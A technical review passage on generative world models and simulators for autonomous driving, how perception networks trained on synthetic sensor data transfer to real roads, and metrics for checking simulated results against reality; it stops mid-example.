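NVIDIA built OmniDreams from Cosmos-Predict2.5, a general video model trained on 200 million clips, according to *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025). Further training used about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. In AlpaSim, OmniDreams replaces NuRec as the camera renderer. It produces no lidar data.

The four-camera version first relates each camera's new frames to its earlier ones, then relates the cameras to each other at each moment. The second step is meant to keep the position of a van that spans two images consistent between them.

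Drift is harder to prevent. When a model trained on real past frames runs on its own output, that output contains small errors that were absent from its training, and each chunk passes them on to the next. NVIDIA therefore had OmniDreams generate its own past frames during training. It measured the remaining drift with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real clips are more alike. Over 20-second runs, FVD rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five. An earlier version went from 109.3 to 409.2, so the training helped, but the images still moved steadily away from real video. NVIDIA's impression is that quality stays decent for minutes.

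The model also uses the first frame of the run and about the last second of video, which is 24 frames for one camera or 32 for four. If a cyclist disappears behind a van for two seconds, the simulator still has the cyclist's box, but the recent frames no longer show the jacket. The model may then generate a different jacket, and software that tracks objects by appearance could count the cyclist as a new person.

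NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec by running four driving systems through the same 501 scenes in each. It counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path. The systems ranked in the same order in both simulators, and NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is "a faithful proxy of the real world" for such tests. The evidence does not support a claim that strong. Three of the four systems were the same driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, with four, two or one cameras, and almost any simulator in which extra cameras help would rank those correctly. The fourth system, which came first in both simulators, was built from OmniDreams. NuRec is also a simulator, and its images become less reliable away from the recorded path.

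NVIDIA also replayed the same simulated drives through NuRec and OmniDreams and grouped them by distance from the recorded path. The two had similar FVD near the path, but farther away NuRec's rose sharply and OmniDreams' rose much less. This is good evidence that the generated video keeps looking like driving video, but weaker evidence that it shows the street correctly, because FVD does not measure whether lane markings are where the real ones are.

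### Waymo, Cosmos and Xiaomi

*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a model that generates both camera and lidar data. Waymo started from Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to carry over what it had learned from ordinary video into the output of Waymo's own lidars. Engineers can control the car's actions and the layout of the road and traffic, and they can use text to control the weather or the whole scene. The model can also convert a dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The announcement gives examples but no benchmark results or independent evaluations, as The Decoder notes in *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

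Cosmos 3, the current family according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* page, handles text, images, video, sound and actions in one network. Developers use it as a starting point and adapt it with their own recordings. Its published overview reports scores for general video generation and for understanding driving scenes, but none for generated driving images, so the overview gives little idea of how a car's detector would respond to those images.

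The Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi combines generation with reconstruction. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) attributes invented details and mismatches between cameras to generating each view independently. Its successor, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), uses a network to turn recorded images into Gaussian blobs in a single pass, then renders the blobs from the car's new position to guide the generator. The guide holds the geometry in place where the cameras recorded the street, and the generator fills in the rest. This should limit drift in the recorded parts.

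### Realistic video and detector scores

NVIDIA also ran two existing networks, the object detector BEVFormer and the lane-line detector LATR, on OmniDreams' output for 1,000 held-out clips. The vehicle score below is an average precision that tolerates some error in distance.

| Version of OmniDreams | FVD (lower is better) | Vehicle score | Lane score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow model that processes the whole clip at once | 26.8 | 0.378 | 0.823 |
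| First version that uses only past frames | 31.7 | 0.221 | 0.775 |
| Final version | 24.8 | 0.400 | 0.828 |
| Final version with a faster decoder | 45.4 | 0.376 | 0.813 |

Between the first two rows, FVD worsened by 18% and the vehicle score fell by 42%. Between the last two, FVD worsened by 83% and the vehicle score fell by 6%. A developer who relied on FVD alone would have misjudged which change hurt the vehicle score more. NVIDIA gives no scores for the same networks on the real clips, so the table ranks the versions but doesn't show how far the best one is from real camera video.

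Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) provide such a ceiling for six earlier models in *WorldLens*. They ran perception networks, trained on real data, on video from each model. The detection score combines how many objects the network finds with how accurately it places them, and the tracking score is higher when the network follows each object without losing it. They measured agreement between cameras by matching image features where neighbouring views overlap.

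| Model | FVD | Detection | Tracking | Camera agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicDrive | 222.0 | 22.4% | 7.9% | 186 |
| DreamForge | 189.8 | 26.7% | 10.3% | 195 |
| X-Scene | 179.7 | 29.9% | 8.8% | 201 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 127.1 | 30.9% | 13.3% | 303 |
| OpenDWM | 90.4 | 22.0% | 6.9% | 211 |
| DiST-4D | 58.1 | 33.2% | 15.3% | 390 |
| Empirical ceiling | – | 44.7% | 36.3% | 571 |

OpenDWM has the second-best FVD but the worst detection and tracking scores. Its tracking is poor even though its objects keep their appearance over time almost as well as the ceiling (83.1 against 83.3). A car can stay the same colour from frame to frame while its size and position on the road imply a changing distance.

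Liang and colleagues tested geometry more directly by fitting Gaussian blobs to the generated videos. If no single 3D scene matches all the frames, the fit produces stray blobs and distorted surfaces. Reconstructions from MagicDrive and DreamForge videos showed many of these flaws when viewed from the side, while those from OpenDWM and DiST-4D were much more coherent.

The study also let a driving system steer in closed loop. It completed at most 13.5% of a route, although its open-loop score, which combines safety, progress and comfort, had reached 79%. It is hard to tell how much of the poor result is due to the generated images, because there is no completion rate for the same system on the same routes without them. The driving system itself may have caused some of the crashes. *HelloWorld* (2026) describes how errors from the driving system and the image generator make each other worse,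 because the driving system bases its decisions on generated images and the generator continues from its own earlier images along a path nobody recorded.

These six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably score better. But appearance and usefulness can differ for any model, because FVD summarises whole clips, while a detector may depend on a few pixels where a tyre meets the road.

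### Does the planner behave the same?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Drive&Gen*, a study that Waymo supported, compared driving plans instead of images. They took 5,000 real scenes and generated a video of each with the same road, traffic, weather and time. For each scene, an end-to-end planner produced ten possible paths from the real video and ten from the generated one. The difference between the two sets is

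$$T = \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\min_j \lVert\tau_i-\tau_j\rVert + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\min_i \lVert\tau_i-\tau_j\rVert,$$

where $\tau_i$ is a path from the real video, $\tau_j$ a path from the generated one, and $M = N = 10$. Each path is thus compared with its nearest counterpart in the other set. The researchers then shuffled the twenty paths into two random groups 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave a larger difference than the real split, the scene failed.

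A perfect generator would pass about 95% of scenes, because the test fails the rest by chance. The generated videos passed 69.6%. When the researchers withheld the boxes, other cars appeared in the wrong places, but 55.3% of scenes still passed, presumably because many plans don't depend on nearby traffic or because ten paths are too few to reveal a difference. The full model's pass rate is therefore only about a third of the way from 55.3% to 95%. Despite the misplaced cars, FVD improved slightly without the boxes, from 39.9 to 39.0.

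The videos were 128 by 128 pixels, too coarse to show a shoulder beside a van, so the result concerns only the broad layout of a scene. The method is more useful than FVD because it tests the planner's response in each scene.

### When camera and lidar disagree

A conventional simulator calculates camera images and lidar points from the same 3D scene, so both place a pedestrian in the same spot. A video model that generates both has to learn this agreement. Suppose a pedestrian half a metre wide stands 20 metres away, and the model places the lidar points half a metre to the side. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the pedestrian is 25 pixels wide in the image and the points are shifted by 25 pixels, so they all miss the pedestrian. Software that combines the sensors might then report two low-confidence objects, or none.

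One way to generate matching video and lidar data is to generate a 3D grid of filled cells first and derive both from it. *LandV* (2026) found that even a precise grid hardly reduced the disagreement between the two. It instead uses separate networks for video and lidar that exchange information wherever a pixel and a lidar direction meet geometrically. It reports that object positions agree better between the two outputs than in earlier methods, with competitive quality for each sensor.

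*Apollo World* (2026) uses one street scene to demonstrate consistency over time. A white car overtaking on the left appears in the left-rear camera at 1.2 seconds, in three cameras at once at 3 seconds, and in the left-front camera at 6 and 8 seconds. The case is demanding, but the developers chose it, and one scene is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

*Sensor2Sensor* (2026), which converts recordings into another vehicle's sensor data, evaluated its lidar with human raters and the Chamfer distance. The raters preferred its lidar to that of the alternatives. The Chamfer distance combines the average distance from each generated point to the nearest real one with the average from each real point to the nearest generated one, and it barely changes when a pedestrian is missing. If 30 points on a pedestrian vanish from a sweep of 110,000, and the nearest remaining points are a metre away,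 the real-to-generated average rises by about a quarter of a millimetre. Running a detector that uses both sensors on matched real and generated data would be a better test of agreement.

### Scenes that never happened

Developers argue for world models because they can generate events that no log contains. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a lorry facing the wrong way and an elephant. OmniDreams can generate snowstorms and pedestrians with natural leg movements, which reconstructions handle badly. Xiaomi argues that collecting more ordinary driving data won't help, because routine trips contain so few collisions. The ability to generate rare events is an advantage over replaying recordings and over game engines with a small stock of 3D models.

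The generator still needs examples of rare events to learn from. Xiaomi produced crashes in the CARLA simulator by disturbing the driving of either the test car or a vehicle added beside it. It also used other video models to add hazards to 10,000 recorded scenes, and people removed the poor results. The new model therefore learns the physics of crashes partly from a game engine or another generator, and it can learn their errors too.

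Rare objects can also be missing from the simulator's list of objects. When NVIDIA inserted an unusual animal into the first image, the image conflicted with the line drawing, which had no box for the animal. After NVIDIA retrained a version with some boxes randomly removed, the animal moved plausibly without one. But the simulator has no position for an animal without a box, so it can't detect a collision between the animal and the car.

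Even with a box, there is no ground truth for how the sensors should record an invented scene. If perception misses a generated pedestrian, the generator may have drawn the person badly or not at all. A human can check whether the pedestrian is visible, but not whether a real camera would have recorded the same faint edge. The elephant's lidar points are even harder to judge, since Waymo's cars have presumably never scanned an elephant. In *Drive&Gen*, plans for rainy versions of the scenes matched the original plans almost as often as before (69.3%). The experiment can't show whether rain hardly matters to that planner or the generated rain lacked the glare and spray that would have changed its plans.

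*X-World 1.6* (2026) uses recorded failures, whose outcomes are known. The simulation starts shortly before the failure, so that the driving software has time to perceive and respond, and engineers check whether the same failure occurs. No such record exists for a tornado, so a safe drive through a generated one is weak evidence of how the software would handle a real storm, though a crash would still give engineers a fault to investigate.

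## Training perception on simulated sensor data

Developers can also train perception networks on examples from the virtual streets they build for tests, whether they make those streets in a game engine, from recordings or with a video model. An occasional odd image does little harm, but an error that recurs in thousands of images can teach a network a rule that fails on real roads.

### How a network learns a simulator's quirks

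Training adjusts a network to reduce its average error on labelled examples. This strengthens the network's reliance on any cue that predicts the label, including cues that exist only in the simulator. If simulated pedestrians always have slightly sharper outlines than the street behind them, the network may come to depend on that difference, even though people would not notice it. The network would then miss real pedestrians, who lack the sharper outlines.

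*Synth It Like KITTI* trained a car detector on simulated lidar scans from CARLA and tested it on KITTI, a set of real recordings from Germany. One version of the detector also received a simulated strength for each return, computed from the camera image and the angle of the surface. This raised average precision on simulated scans from 89.6% to 89.9% but lowered it on real scans from 64.3% to 55.5%. The detector had evidently learned a pattern in the simulated strengths that real ones don't follow.

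Geometry can mislead a network in the same way. The UrbanTwin challenge, the 2026 competition that Chen and Kuo entered, allows only synthetic training data. At one of its two junctions, V2X-Real in Los Angeles, the lidar tilts by about 6.5 degrees, which changes the height of the ground by 3.4 metres over a distance of 30 metres. *Winning Solution to UrbanTwin Sim2Real LiDAR Challenge 2026 (V2X-Real Track)* (Kumar and Soni, 2026) describes detectors trained on level ground. A person would still recognise the tilted street, but the detectors' training data had always placed the road at one height. Levelling each real scan before detection more than doubled their mean average precision.

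Some of the gap comes from the labels. CARLA draws a box around the whole car, whereas people who label real scans tend to fit the box to the visible points. *Synth It Like KITTI* therefore shortened each simulated box by $0.2 + 0.25d$ metres, where $d$ is how much longer the box is than the points inside it. If the lidar hit only 2.5 metres of a 4.5-metre car, the box became 0.7 metres shorter. Training on the same point clouds with the shortened boxes raised the detector's score on real scans from 37.3% to 62.8%. Both versions scored about 81% on a looser measure, the overlap of the boxes in the camera image, because the detector trained on the original boxes had found the cars but drawn their boxes too large.

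### Scores with synthetic, real and mixed data

*RealDriveSim* (Jadon, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a synthetic dataset of 133,780 frames with camera images and lidar scans. *CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2025) trains a segmentation network on CARLA images, with and without a step that makes them look more realistic. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (Zhu, Lin and Wu, 2026) trains 13 detectors on 4,200 real images, either alone or combined with 2,100 or 4,200 images from Unreal Engine.

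All scores below are percentages on real test data. Detection rows give average precision. Segmentation rows give mean intersection over union, which is calculated for each class by dividing the number of pixels or points that both the network and the annotators assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it, then averaging over the classes. Networks and scoring rules differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row.

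| Sensor and real test data | Source of synthetic data | Synthetic only | Real only | Synthetic and real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: Cityscapes, segmentation | CARLA (Pasios and Nikolaidis) | 16.5 | 51.5 | not tested |
| Camera: Cityscapes, segmentation | CARLA, made more realistic (Pasios and Nikolaidis) | 30.2 | 51.5 | not tested |
| Camera: Cityscapes, detection | RealDriveSim (Jadon and colleagues) | 48.6 | not reported | 64.8 |
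| Camera: Chinese rural roads, YOLO11m detector | Unreal Engine (Zhu and colleagues) | not tested | 73.3 | 75.8 with 2,100 synthetic images; 70.7 with 4,200 |
| Camera: Chinese rural roads, RT-DETR-L detector | Unreal Engine (Zhu and colleagues) | not tested | 73.6 | 69.2 with 2,100 synthetic images; 69.1 with 4,200 |
| Lidar: KITTI, cars | CARLA (*Synth It Like KITTI*) | 64.3 | 82.9 | 81.6 with 400 real frames; 82.8 with all |
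| Lidar: KITTI, cars | RealDriveSim (Jadon and colleagues) | 16.5 | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| Lidar: SemanticKITTI, segmentation | RealDriveSim (Jadon and colleagues) | 28.2 | 60.3 | 63.5 |
| Lidar: SemanticPOSS, segmentation | RealDriveSim (Jadon and colleagues) | 34.8 | 50.6 | 59.0 |
| Lidar: V2X-Real junction, 3 classes | Digital twin (Chen and Kuo) | 50.1 | not allowed | not allowed |
| Lidar: LUMPI junction, 7 classes | Digital twin (Chen and Kuo) | 20.5 | not allowed | not allowed |

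Wherever the table has both figures, training on synthetic data alone gave much worse results than training on real data. The two KITTI rows can't be used to rank the simulators, because the detectors differ and only *Synth It Like KITTI* describes fitting its boxes to the annotators' habits. The LUMPI score is low partly because of the test itself. In real recordings from the same session, 21% of the labelled cars contained no lidar points, so no detector could have found them.

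Adding synthetic data to real data improved lidar segmentation most, by 3 and 8 points. It barely changed the score for cars, which are already common in KITTI.

Zhu and colleagues' full results only weakly support their conclusion that one synthetic image for every two real ones is the best mixture. With 2,100 synthetic images, five detectors improved, one stayed the same and seven got worse. With 4,200, twelve of the thirteen got worse, by about three points on average. The real test images probably came from the same two and a half hours of driving as the real training images, which favours real data. The synthetic images might have helped more on roads in another province.

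For years, researchers measured progress by training on images from the game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V) and testing on Cityscapes, which shows German streets. The makers of the usual GTA V dataset, from 2016, captured 25,000 labelled images in 49 hours. Jadon and colleagues found that a modern segmentation network scores 45.1% on Cityscapes after training on GTA V alone. They used none of the remedies described below because they wanted to compare the raw data. *Evaluating a GAN for enhancing camera simulation for robotics* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022) reports a score of 82.3% for a different network trained on real images.

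### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies the properties that a simulator is likely to get wrong. If $\xi$ stands for one random choice of paint, light, sensor tilt and so on, training looks for the network settings $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{sim}(\xi)}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y)\right],$$

where $x$ is an image or scan, $y$ its label, $f_\theta(x)$ the network's answer and $L$ the error. When the sharpness of pedestrians' outlines varies at random, sharpness no longer predicts the label, and the network has to use something else. Real streets should then look like one more variation.

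*Synth It Like KITTI* randomised the traffic, parked cars, street furniture, town and sensor tilt. Its researchers couldn't isolate the effect of this because CARLA's traffic differs from run to run. They compared their results with those of an earlier CARLA project that lacked both the randomisation and their improved lidar model, and concluded that the lidar model had probably contributed more than the randomisation.

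Randomisation can also destroy useful cues. A network trained on brake lights of every colour can't learn that red ones matter. Nor can randomisation vary objects that the simulator doesn't contain. When Chen and Kuo checked their detector on real scans from V2X-Real, two thirds of its confident pedestrian detections lay on bollards, bins, shrubs and other clutter missing from the digital twin. They added eight kinds of unlabelled clutter so that the detector would learn to ignore it. At LUMPI, the pedestrian score of the first network trained this way rose by 0.062 on validation data but by only 0.009 in the test.

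### Making rendered images look real

Another remedy is to pass each rendered image through a network that redraws it in the style of real photographs. These networks often change the content as well. If real photographs show more trees near the top than rendered images do, the network can make its output more convincing by adding trees to the sky.

Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement (EPE) reduces this risk by giving the enhancing network class labels and values that the game engine already stores for every pixel, such as the distance, the direction the surface faces, its colour and its shininess. During training, a second network scores how real each kind of object looks, comparing patches of similar content, and a separate penalty discourages changes to the image's structure. CARLA2Real applies EPE to CARLA.

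Pasios and Nikolaidis trained one segmentation network on images from a CARLA town, one on enhanced versions of the same images and one on Cityscapes. They then tested all three on other Cityscapes images. The scores show which classes the enhancement helped.

| Class | Trained on CARLA | Trained on enhanced CARLA | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 27.8% | 84.9% | 91.6% |
| Buildings | 25.1% | 56.2% | 70.9% |
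| Cars | 33.3% | 38.1% | 84.3% |
| Buses | 1.2% | 3.7% | 33.8% |
| People | 0.6% | 6.4% | 28.2% |

The network trained on raw CARLA images could not reliably recognise a road, probably because the texture was wrong, and enhancing the images with EPE largely solved this problem. EPE did little for cars and people, because it is designed to keep their shapes and CARLA has few 3D models to choose from, including only one bus. The enhancing network learned its style from Cityscapes, so the gains may be smaller for other cities and cameras.

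Elmquist and colleagues describe three ways such networks can harm a simulation. Their output can flicker between frames, contain artefacts that confuse a detector, or change the content so that it no longer matches the labels. For example, EPE sometimes removed palm trees from GTA V images, while the labels still marked those pixels as vegetation. If a network smoothed away the visible shoulder of a pedestrian behind a van, the bounding box would remain, and the detector would learn to report pedestrians where none is visible.

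### Aligning features

Feature alignment leaves the images alone and changes what the perception network computes from them. It needs real images but no labels for them. A common version trains the network $F$, which turns an image into features (lists of numbers), against a second network $D$, which estimates the probability that the features came from a simulated image:

$$\min_F \max_D\; L_{\text{task}}(F) + \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{sim}}[\log D(F(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{real}}[\log(1-D(F(x)))]\right).$$

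$L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on labelled simulated images, and $\lambda$ weights the alignment. $D$ learns to tell the two sources apart, while $F$ changes until $D$ can no longer do so. Cues that exist only in the simulator should then disappear from the features.

Matching simulated features to real ones can go wrong when the simulator contains a different mix of objects. If buses make up 10% of simulated objects but 2% of real ones, the features can match overall only when about 8% of the real objects have bus-like features despite not being buses. Similar features don't guarantee a better training set either. Pasios and Nikolaidis compared EPE with VSAIT, an image translator that doesn't use the engine's stored values. In an older CARLA town, VSAIT's images had features closer to those of Cityscapes in three of six comparisons, yet the segmentation network trained on them scored 27.5%,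 against 31.9% with EPE.

### Adding real data

Developers can fine-tune a synthetically trained network on a small amount of labelled real data. In *Synth It Like KITTI*, fine-tuning on 400 real frames raised the car score from 64.3% to 81.6%, close to the 82.9% from training on the full real set. It also left almost no difference between CARLA's boxes and the shortened ones (81.5% against 81.4%). The experiment doesn't include a detector trained on those 400 frames alone, so it doesn't show how much the synthetic data contributed.

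Outside driving, *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) tested pallet detectors, including some trained on small amounts of real data. Adding synthetic images reduced the number of real images needed. The best detectors trained on synthetic images alone outperformed only the one trained on a tenth of the real data.

When real data are scarce, training on synthetic data first and real data afterwards can work better than mixing them. *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025) used between 2.5% and 10% of a real dataset of everyday objects, and training on synthetic images first did better in 10 of 12 comparisons. When Jadon and colleagues used all the available real data, the two approaches differed by less than one point on both lidar segmentation datasets.

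Brief training on real data from one town can fit the network too closely to that town. It may also weaken what the network learned about objects that appear only in the simulator, which is a reason to keep some synthetic examples in the mixture. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) chooses the mixture by repeatedly training a driving model, testing it and adjusting the types and numbers of synthetic scenes. This gave better results on the NAVSIM benchmark with fewer synthetic examples, though the researchers tried only two models.

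### Putting simulated objects into real scans

Developers can also keep the real background and simulate only the objects. This preserves the clutter and the sensor's habits, and every inserted object comes with an exact label. Kumar and Soni used a variant that rebuilds the background from statistics:

1. They divided the lidar's view into small angular cells and used unlabelled real scans to estimate, for each cell, the typical distance and how often a pulse returns nothing.
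2. They generated backgrounds from these estimates and placed 14 to 35 simulated road users on the ground in each.
3. They deleted the background points behind each object, since the object would have blocked them.

Missing lidar returns are an important difference between the real and synthetic scans. The real scans record each missing return as a point at the sensor's own position. Upganlawar (2026), in *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling*, found that these points make up about 31% of the real data and that the synthetic scans had none.

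Pasting simulated objects into a real background causes labelling errors if the background already contains unlabelled road users. An unlabelled parked car, for example, trains the detector to treat parked cars as background. Kumar and Soni therefore removed the points inside any box that a detector had confidently predicted, although objects that the detector missed would have remained. An inserted object with the wrong size or point density also gives the network a false cue, because it stands out from its surroundings. Kumar and Soni's simulated trucks were about 8.5 metres long before resizing, compared with 6 metres for most real trucks.

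Their combined score in the challenge implies a mean average precision of at least 58% on V2X-Real, compared with 50% for Chen and Kuo. The two entries also used different detectors and combined them differently, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from the backgrounds.

### Can variety replace realism?

Supporters of synthetic training argue that it doesn't need an accurate simulator, because a network trained on enough variety will cope with the real world. The evidence for this is good where real examples are rare. On SemanticPOSS, adding RealDriveSim raised the score for traffic cones from 7.9% to 42.9% and for bins from 14.5% to 36.5%. SynLiDAR, an older synthetic dataset that did worse overall, raised them almost as much, to 37.7% and 34.7%. For objects this rare, having any examples evidently mattered more than having accurate ones.

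Common classes improved less, and some got worse. On SemanticKITTI, joint training with RealDriveSim raised the score for trucks from 62.1% to 76.5% and left the score for roads at 93%, but lowered the score for terrain, such as grass, from 78.0% to 70.8%.

Photorealism alone is also a poor guide to how useful a dataset is for training. Synscapes, which was path-traced to resemble Cityscapes, scored 51.7% on Cityscapes, against 45.1% for GTA V. On BDD100K, which shows American streets, GTA V scored 43.7% and Synscapes 35.4%. GTA V has older graphics, but it is set in an imitation of Los Angeles. These results support the case against pursuing realism, but they also show that variety helps only if it covers the streets where the car will drive.

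Scores on simulated data don't reliably predict performance on the road. The CARLA-trained detector in *Synth It Like KITTI* scored 89.6% in simulation and 64.3% on real scans. Among the versions with shortened boxes, the one that did best on simulated scans was one of the worst on real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues warn of a similar problem in robotics, where a trained system can score well by exploiting a simulator's errors. Randomising the test set doesn't solve this, because the set then contains conditions in proportions that no road has.

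Even real validation data can be misleading if they come from a different recording session from the test. Chen and Kuo's car detector scored 0.88 on their first set of real validation recordings from the LUMPI junction but 0.65 in the test at the same junction. Recordings from the same session as the test predicted its results much better.

### Better for testing, worse for training

In their study of camera components, Elmquist and colleagues matched the colours of GTA V images to Cityscapes, which made the images better for testing but worse for training. They attribute this to the variety of the data and the robustness of the network. Matching every image to one camera's average colour may remove variation that is useful for training.

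Elmquist and colleagues tested a network trained only on Cityscapes and found that enhancing GTA V images with EPE brought its performance on them 20 to 30% closer to its performance on real images. For a network also trained on a second real dataset, performance on the original GTA V images was the better predictor of real performance. When networks were trained on the GTA V images, enhancement reduced the gap between their score on the kind of images they trained on and their score on Cityscapes to about a third of its original size.

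That last measure has a weakness, because a network that does equally badly on both kinds of images has no gap. Elmquist and colleagues looked for the simulation with the smallest difference from reality, and they say this need not be the one that trains the best network. A developer who wants a better detector should therefore compare scores on real images.

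## Testing whether simulated results match the road

A simulated test is reliable if the software brakes late, misses a pedestrian or leaves its lane in the same situations as on a real road. Developers can check this by comparing simulated and real sensor signals, finished images, perception outputs and driving. A match at one stage does not guarantee a match at the next.

### Known targets on a test track

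NVIDIA's lidar experiment with reflective panels was part of a longer validation of its simulator, DRIVE Sim. NVIDIA first checked the direction and firing time of each simulated laser against the sensor's specification. The average deviation was zero, and the only spread came from random noise that NVIDIA had deliberately added.

NVIDIA then recorded at least 200 sweeps of each panel at each of five distances and rebuilt the set-up in simulation. It compared the real and simulated sweeps on measured distance, return strength and hit ratio, which is the number of points on the panel divided by the number expected from the firing pattern. NVIDIA used the same simulator settings throughout, so tuning them to each measurement can't explain the agreement.

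The hit ratios matched well, but the return strengths did not. For the panel that reflects 84% of the light, the averages on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

| Distance | Real lidar | Simulated lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 12 m | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| 22 m | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 52 m | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 101 m | 0.33 | 0.32 |

NVIDIA judged the agreement by the spread of the values and disregarded the averages, again citing the sensor's calibration and the panel's uncertain reflectivity. Those unknowns could explain a constant offset, but they don't easily explain why the simulated strength falls by more than half with distance while the real strength stays flat. The real sensor probably corrects its strengths for distance and the simulator does not. If so, the match at 101 metres is a coincidence.

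NVIDIA also placed a sheet of clear plastic 1 metre in front of each panel. Below 100 metres, the simulated and real hit ratios still differed by less than 10%. At 103 metres, the real lidar returned 59% of the expected points from the dark panel and 46% from the bright one, while the simulator returned 78% from both. NVIDIA attributes much of the gap to sunlight glinting off the plastic, which the simulator doesn't model. For the bright panel, the simulator returned 68% more points than the real lidar. NVIDIA reports this error as 41% because it divides the difference by the simulated figure.

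Tests like this can reveal a fault in one part of a sensor model because the correct result is known. But few objects on a street have a known reflectivity, and the test doesn't show whether the extra points would change a detector's output.

### Image similarity

The oldest image measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), compares a simulated image with a real one pixel by pixel:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

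MSE is the average squared difference between the pixels, whose brightness runs from 0 to 255. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows $x$ and $y$ of the two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness of a window, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, which is high when the two windows get brighter and darker in the same places. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1.

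Both measures can miss errors that matter for driving. In an image of 704 by 1,280 pixels, a distant pedestrian might cover 20 by 50. If the simulator leaves the pedestrian out, and the road behind differs from the pedestrian by 50 brightness levels, the PSNR is about 44 decibels. If the simulator draws the pedestrian perfectly but makes the whole image 5 levels too bright, the PSNR is only 34 decibels, which is a worse score.

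LPIPS comes closer to how a car's perception system works because it compares features computed by a neural network, but that network is not the one in the car. Chen and Negrut (2024) argue in *Instance Performance Difference* that SSIM and LPIPS both need real and simulated images that match pixel for pixel. Such a match is nearly impossible outside a laboratory, because a slight error in the camera's position shifts every edge in the image.

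FID doesn't need matching images, but it can't show whether any single image is right. It also doesn't measure how a particular detector performs, which helps explain why it predicted detection agreement only loosely in the NeuRAD experiments.

### Detections of matched objects

The alternative is to run a perception network on both kinds of data and compare its output. The contextualised performance method of Elmquist and colleagues, which they used to study camera components, does this without matching images. It proceeds as follows:

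1. It scores every labelled object by box overlap, with 0 for a missed object.
2. For one object, it finds all real and simulated objects in similar surroundings, by comparing the labels in a patch of 120 by 120 pixels around each.
3. It compares the two groups of scores using the Wasserstein distance. For lists of equal length, this means sorting both and averaging the differences.
4. It repeats this for every object and averages the results.

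If three real cones score 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and three similar simulated cones score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the distance is 0.2. The method also reports the share of real objects that have a simulated counterpart, and objects without one are left out of the comparison. In the laboratory, about half of the cones had a match. When the laboratory was compared with a simulated hallway, fewer than a fifth of the green cones had one. In the hallway images, the cones without a match tended to stand in more complicated surroundings, so the score covered mainly the easy cases.

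Sorting the scores also removes the link between each score and its object. If the detector misses one cone in the real images and a different but similar cone in the simulated ones, the distance is 0.

Chen and Negrut's Instance Performance Difference keeps the identities. It pairs each real object with its own simulated copy and averages the difference in score:

$$\mathrm{IPD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|s_i^{\text{real}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}\right|.$$

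Researchers tested a measure of the difference between simulated and real images on photographs of a replica of lunar terrain, which they simulated with two formulas for how rock reflects light. With a rock detector trained on the photographs, the difference was 0.23 for one formula and 0.32 for the other, so the first produced more realistic images. Average precision could have misled them, because a detector trained on a varied synthetic set can score well even when that set looks unlike reality.

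Part of that 0.23 may come from the detector rather than the images. Elmquist and colleagues rendered the same laboratory scenes repeatedly, moving the camera by about 1 centimetre and turning it by about 1 degree. The images barely differed, but comparing cone by cone gave a larger difference than comparing groups. Chen and Negrut report no such baseline. Their formula also covers only real objects and their copies, so it doesn't count a phantom rock that appears in just one of the two images, although a phantom pedestrian can make a car brake suddenly.

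### Paths and test results

Detection measures do not assess how the car drives. The highway study's detection agreement and plan discrepancy extend the comparison to the planned path, and a closed-loop test can compare the paths the cars drove. The Fréchet distance is a common measure of how much those paths differ. It is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other, if neither may turn back.

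A simulated path can be close to the real one even when the test results differ. If the virtual car stops 10 centimetres before a pedestrian and the real car stops 10 centimetres too late, the paths differ by only 20 centimetres, but the results are opposite. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask for paired runs in simulation and reality, with a full count of the cases where the results agree.

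Suppose a developer runs 100 tests, each once in simulation and once in reality. The car passes both times in 85 tests, fails both times in 5, passes only in simulation in 5, and passes only in reality in 5. The pass rate is 90% in both, but the simulator misses half of the real failures, and half of the failures it reports are false alarms. Simulated runs can also differ when repeated, so each test needs several runs.

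Developers often summarise agreement as a correlation, which shows whether versions that do well in simulation also do well in reality. For scores $x_i$ and $y_i$ with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}.$$

In this invented example, five versions of the driving software face a dummy pedestrian who steps out from behind a van:

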